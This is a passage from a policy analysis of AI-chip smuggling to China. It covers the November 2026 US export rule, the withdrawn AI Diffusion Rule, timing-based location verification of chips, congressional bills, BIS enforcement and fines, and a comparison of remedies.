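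Smugglers can also buy inside the United States, as Hao Global did, because the new rule does not cover domestic sales. Only the later shipment abroad needs a licence, and smugglers who falsely describe servers as adapter cards will not apply for one.

The five listed countries don't include India or Taiwan, although an Indian drug company sent about 8,000 H100s to Russia in 2024 and the Taiwanese indictment over B300s concerns servers that left Taiwan. An earlier draft included Norway and South Africa, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026), but the published rule does not. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, but smugglers can probably register a company in a new country faster than the government can agree to add it. Commerce has also threatened import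 restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, Stan reports.

The limits on renting could increase smuggling. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies were renting about 1 million H100e abroad at the end of 2025. If they lost that capacity and replaced a tenth of it with smuggled chips, they would need another 100,000 H100e, about a fifth of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers delivered in 2025. Data centres that lose their Chinese tenants may also be left with thousands of idle chips, and would be more tempted to sell them to a Shenzhen dealer. Nobody has measured either effect yet, but Chinese companies expected the rule and tried to secure rented capacity before it arrived.

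### The country tiers that never took effect

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have left fewer gaps between countries. BIS issued it on 15 January 2025, and companies were to comply from 15 May. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, arguing in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled American innovation. The November 2026 rule formally removed the Diffusion Rule from the regulations.

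It sorted the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, could buy chips with few limits. Arms-embargoed countries could get almost none. Every other country, including India and all five countries on the new list, was in the middle tier and could import chips totalling up to about 790 million TPP (roughly 50,000 H100s) through 2027 under ordinary licences. Large cloud companies could apply for separate allowances if they met security standards.

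| | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Worldwide, in three tiers | Five added to those already controlled |
| Limit on a country's total | Yes, in the middle tier | None |
| Small orders | No licence below a yearly limit per buyer | Licence needed unless the buyer is American-owned or another exception applies |
| Chinese customers of foreign data centres | Limits mainly on who owned the chips | Licence above 12 million TPP |
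| Status | Never enforced | In force |

A national limit would have worked like a crude capacity test. Licensed purchases by all companies in Thailand, honest or not, would have counted towards the same total, however many front companies a smuggler set up there.

The exception for small orders was a weakness. Each buyer could get up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s, so ten front companies could have bought 17,000. The purchases would have left a record, because buyers had to sign a certificate and BIS had to be notified before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, according to JD Supra, which publishes law firms' briefings. The new rule drops the exception, so small buyers, such as a Malaysian university that wants one eight-chip server, now generally have to wait for a licence.

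The older rule had changed the regulations that required licences for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so withdrawing it also left exporters unsure whether that requirement still applied. BIS confirmed only on 31 May 2026 that it did, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. A defendant charged over a sale during that year of uncertainty could argue that the violation was not wilful, because the law was unclear.

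### Checking a chip's location by timing its replies

Licences depend on what buyers say before a sale. Location verification would check where the chips are afterwards.

In the version that researchers most often propose, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the time taken shows how far away it can be. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and has to make the journey twice, so

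maximum distance = 200 × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

Suppose the trusted server is in Singapore, the owner says that the chip is just across the border in Johor, and the reply takes 5 milliseconds. The chip can be at most

200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 kilometres away.

Even if the signal travelled the whole way at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the chip could be no more than 750 kilometres away. The nearest part of China, the island of Hainan, is around 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so this chip is not in China. A round trip to a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds at the speed of light in a vacuum and 26 through fibre.

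A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to the server but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a chip in Shenzhen can't pass for one in Johor. A chip in Johor can still be mistaken for one in Shenzhen, because a reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from Johor over a slow connection. The server can repeat the test many times and use the fastest reply, but a chip on a bad network may never reply fast enough to show that it is in Johor.

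The method also needs trusted servers close to the chips. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to answer a server in the city within about a millisecond to show that it isn't in China. Ordinary network equipment can easily add that much delay.

A bigger problem is that a chip can't respond if its server is still in a box or on a network with no internet connection, which is how a military laboratory might run it. If the chips that Megaspeed imported had carried the feature, the missing ones would have failed to respond whether they were in a Malaysian warehouse or in Shanghai. But Nvidia would have known the serial numbers of the machines that didn't respond and could have asked to see them. The feature would be more useful if chips stopped working after missing several checks, though a fault in the system could then also disable chips belonging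 to honest owners.

Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could also use a computer in Johor to respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Extracting a key is difficult, and in a well-designed system the attacker would have to repeat the work for every chip. Timing also can't be used to identify who is using a chip, so it can't detect a Chinese tenant in a Malaysian data centre.

According to The Tech Portal, American officials have already tried a simpler method, hiding tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips. Unlike timing, a tracker can work while the machines are still in boxes. But smugglers usually repack the goods and could find the tracker then.

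### Nvidia's objections and the bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require controlled chips to have location verification within 180 days of the bill becoming law. Sellers would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved or tampered with. The bill doesn't specify a verification method, so the method could be a software update instead of a change to the chip.

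Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips should have no "kill switches" or back doors, because hackers and hostile governments would find and use them. The fear that such features would drive away foreign customers is reasonable, since Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia a few days earlier over suspected back doors in the H20. But Nvidia's argument is much stronger against remote shutdown than against location checks, because a location check that only answers a timing request can't switch anything off.

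The industry also doubts that the technology is ready. The American chip makers' association opposed the bill in March, saying it could not support blanket requirements for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" (SIA, 2026). A 180-day deadline does look short for a mechanism that would have to work on every controlled chip sold. The claim that such a mechanism may be infeasible is weaker, because Nvidia announced software in December 2025 that lets data-centre owners monitor their chips, including their location. That software is optional, so it won't help with an owner who is smuggling.

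In mid-November 2026, senators were still proposing to have the Commerce Department track AI chips, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Other Senate bills would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, or press the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chip makers. Bills not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

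### Inspectors, fines and a year without new blacklistings

BIS is a small agency for its workload. Congress gave it about $191 million for 2025 and about $235 million for 2026 to cover licensing and enforcement for every kind of controlled product. The 2026 budget is less than half the value of the servers that allegedly went from Company-1 to China in a few weeks. BIS has had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, and in 2025 one of them was responsible for both Southeast Asia and Australia. The larger 2026 budget may have paid for more officers since then. BIS carries out somewhat more than a thousand checks on foreign buyers a year, and most of these checks don't involve AI chips.

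The new rule gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) much more work. Its officials now have to judge whether a data centre in Thailand is real, read the monthly reports, and decide by February which Chinese tenants can stay. If BIS does not get more staff, either honest buyers will wait a long time or officials will approve applications without looking closely.

The penalties are severe on paper. A wilful violation can bring 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. BIS can also impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction without proving that the violation was wilful. Applied to the two deals with known prices, and ignoring other costs, that fine would wipe out the expected profit if the smuggler paid it often enough:

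| Dealer | Profit | Fine of twice the sale price | Share of deals fined that removes the profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mike" | $50 million | $460 million | 11% |
| Leslie Zhou | $53 million | $206 million | 26% |

These shares don't look impossibly high next to Epoch AI's guess that a quarter of smuggling is detected. But detecting a scheme doesn't ensure that the government can collect a fine. A dealer in Shenzhen can ignore the fine, and a shell company like Hao Global has almost no assets to seize. BIS's record penalty, $300 million in 2023, was against the American disk-drive maker Seagate for sales to Huawei. Large fines are therefore useful mostly because they give suppliers a reason to check their customers, and they do little to deter smugglers.

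BIS can also put a company on the Entity List, which is much faster than a trial and needs no conviction. Yet during a truce in the trade dispute with China, it added no companies between October 2025 and 23 November 2026, when it listed Megaspeed and six others. Global News reports that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing.

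The truce also weakened the list's coverage of subsidiaries. In September 2025, BIS had extended the list automatically to companies at least half owned by a listed company. Six weeks later, BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) put that extension on hold. During the suspension, a listed company can keep buying through a subsidiary until BIS lists the subsidiary by name.

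More staff would not have solved this. Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and if Trump's account is right, the government had enough information to act and chose to wait. The same could happen with the new licence rule, since an administration that wants good relations with Beijing can approve licences generously or not enforce the rule. China's foreign ministry has called the rule economic coercion and promised to respond.

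### Which remedies look most useful?

| Proposal | Step it would interrupt | Cost to honest buyers | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter licences | The order, before the supplier ships | Delay, and some refusals | Would have covered most known cases; no results yet |
| Chip tracking | Removal from the declared site | Some loss of privacy; a risk of false alarms | The physics is sound, but no government has required it |
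| More inspectors | Storage and installation | Occasional visits | Good if they choose which machines to test |
| Rewards for informants | Any step that a witness sees | Very low | A tip started Singapore's fraud case |
| More legal sales to China | The Chinese customer's order | More competition for scarce chips | Mixed, and Beijing has blocked most deliveries |

Licences reach the most chips, and they are also the most expensive for everyone else. Suppose a Malaysian company has a finished building for 10,000 accelerators, which it plans to rent out at an illustrative $2 per hour each. Waiting 60 days for a licence would cost it

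10,000 × $2 × 24 × 60 ≈ $29 million

in revenue. Its American competitor next door would not have to wait. BIS could reduce the cost by deciding quickly on companies whose sites it has already inspected, so licensing would probably work best with more inspectors.

Inspectors cost little compared with the chips they check. If each one cost $1 million a year and made 40 visits (both numbers are invented), twenty inspectors could make 800 visits for $20 million, about what 400 smuggled chips sell for in China. The inspectors would have to choose for themselves which machines to test, and would need the host country's permission.

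Chip tracking would help those inspectors decide where to go. A list of 500 machines in one warehouse that are not responding is a much better lead than a company website with little on it. Tracking would also be the only one of these measures that continues after an inspector has left. There is a good case for trying it on new chips sold to the five listed countries before requiring it everywhere. A trial would show how often chips that have not been diverted fail the test, which nobody yet knows on a large scale.

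Informants could help where documents are false and the seller's own staff are involved. The alleged Supermicro scheme needed many helpers, any of whom could have reported it. A 2025 Senate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay informants 10 to 30% of any resulting fines. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has a similar programme for financial fraud, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2011. However, because the reward would come from the fine, an informant who exposed a shell company with no money would get nothing unless the government paid from a separate fund.

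Nvidia and Trump prefer the proposal to sell more chips legally. On the day the rule came out, Trump called sales of less advanced chips "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Some evidence suggests that legal supply reduces smuggling. Researchers found little smuggling in 2023 while Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800, and dealers may have done especially well during the H20 ban of 2025.

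But the United States can undercut smugglers only by selling the same chips, and it still bans the sale of the Blackwells they bring into China. If Beijing had let in all 879,000 chips that Washington approved, the black market for H200s might well have collapsed, but China would have gained more American computing power than it had through smuggling. Legal sales make sense as a way to earn money from China or keep its companies dependent on Nvidia, but sales on that scale would undermine efforts to limit China's computing power more than the smuggling they replaced.
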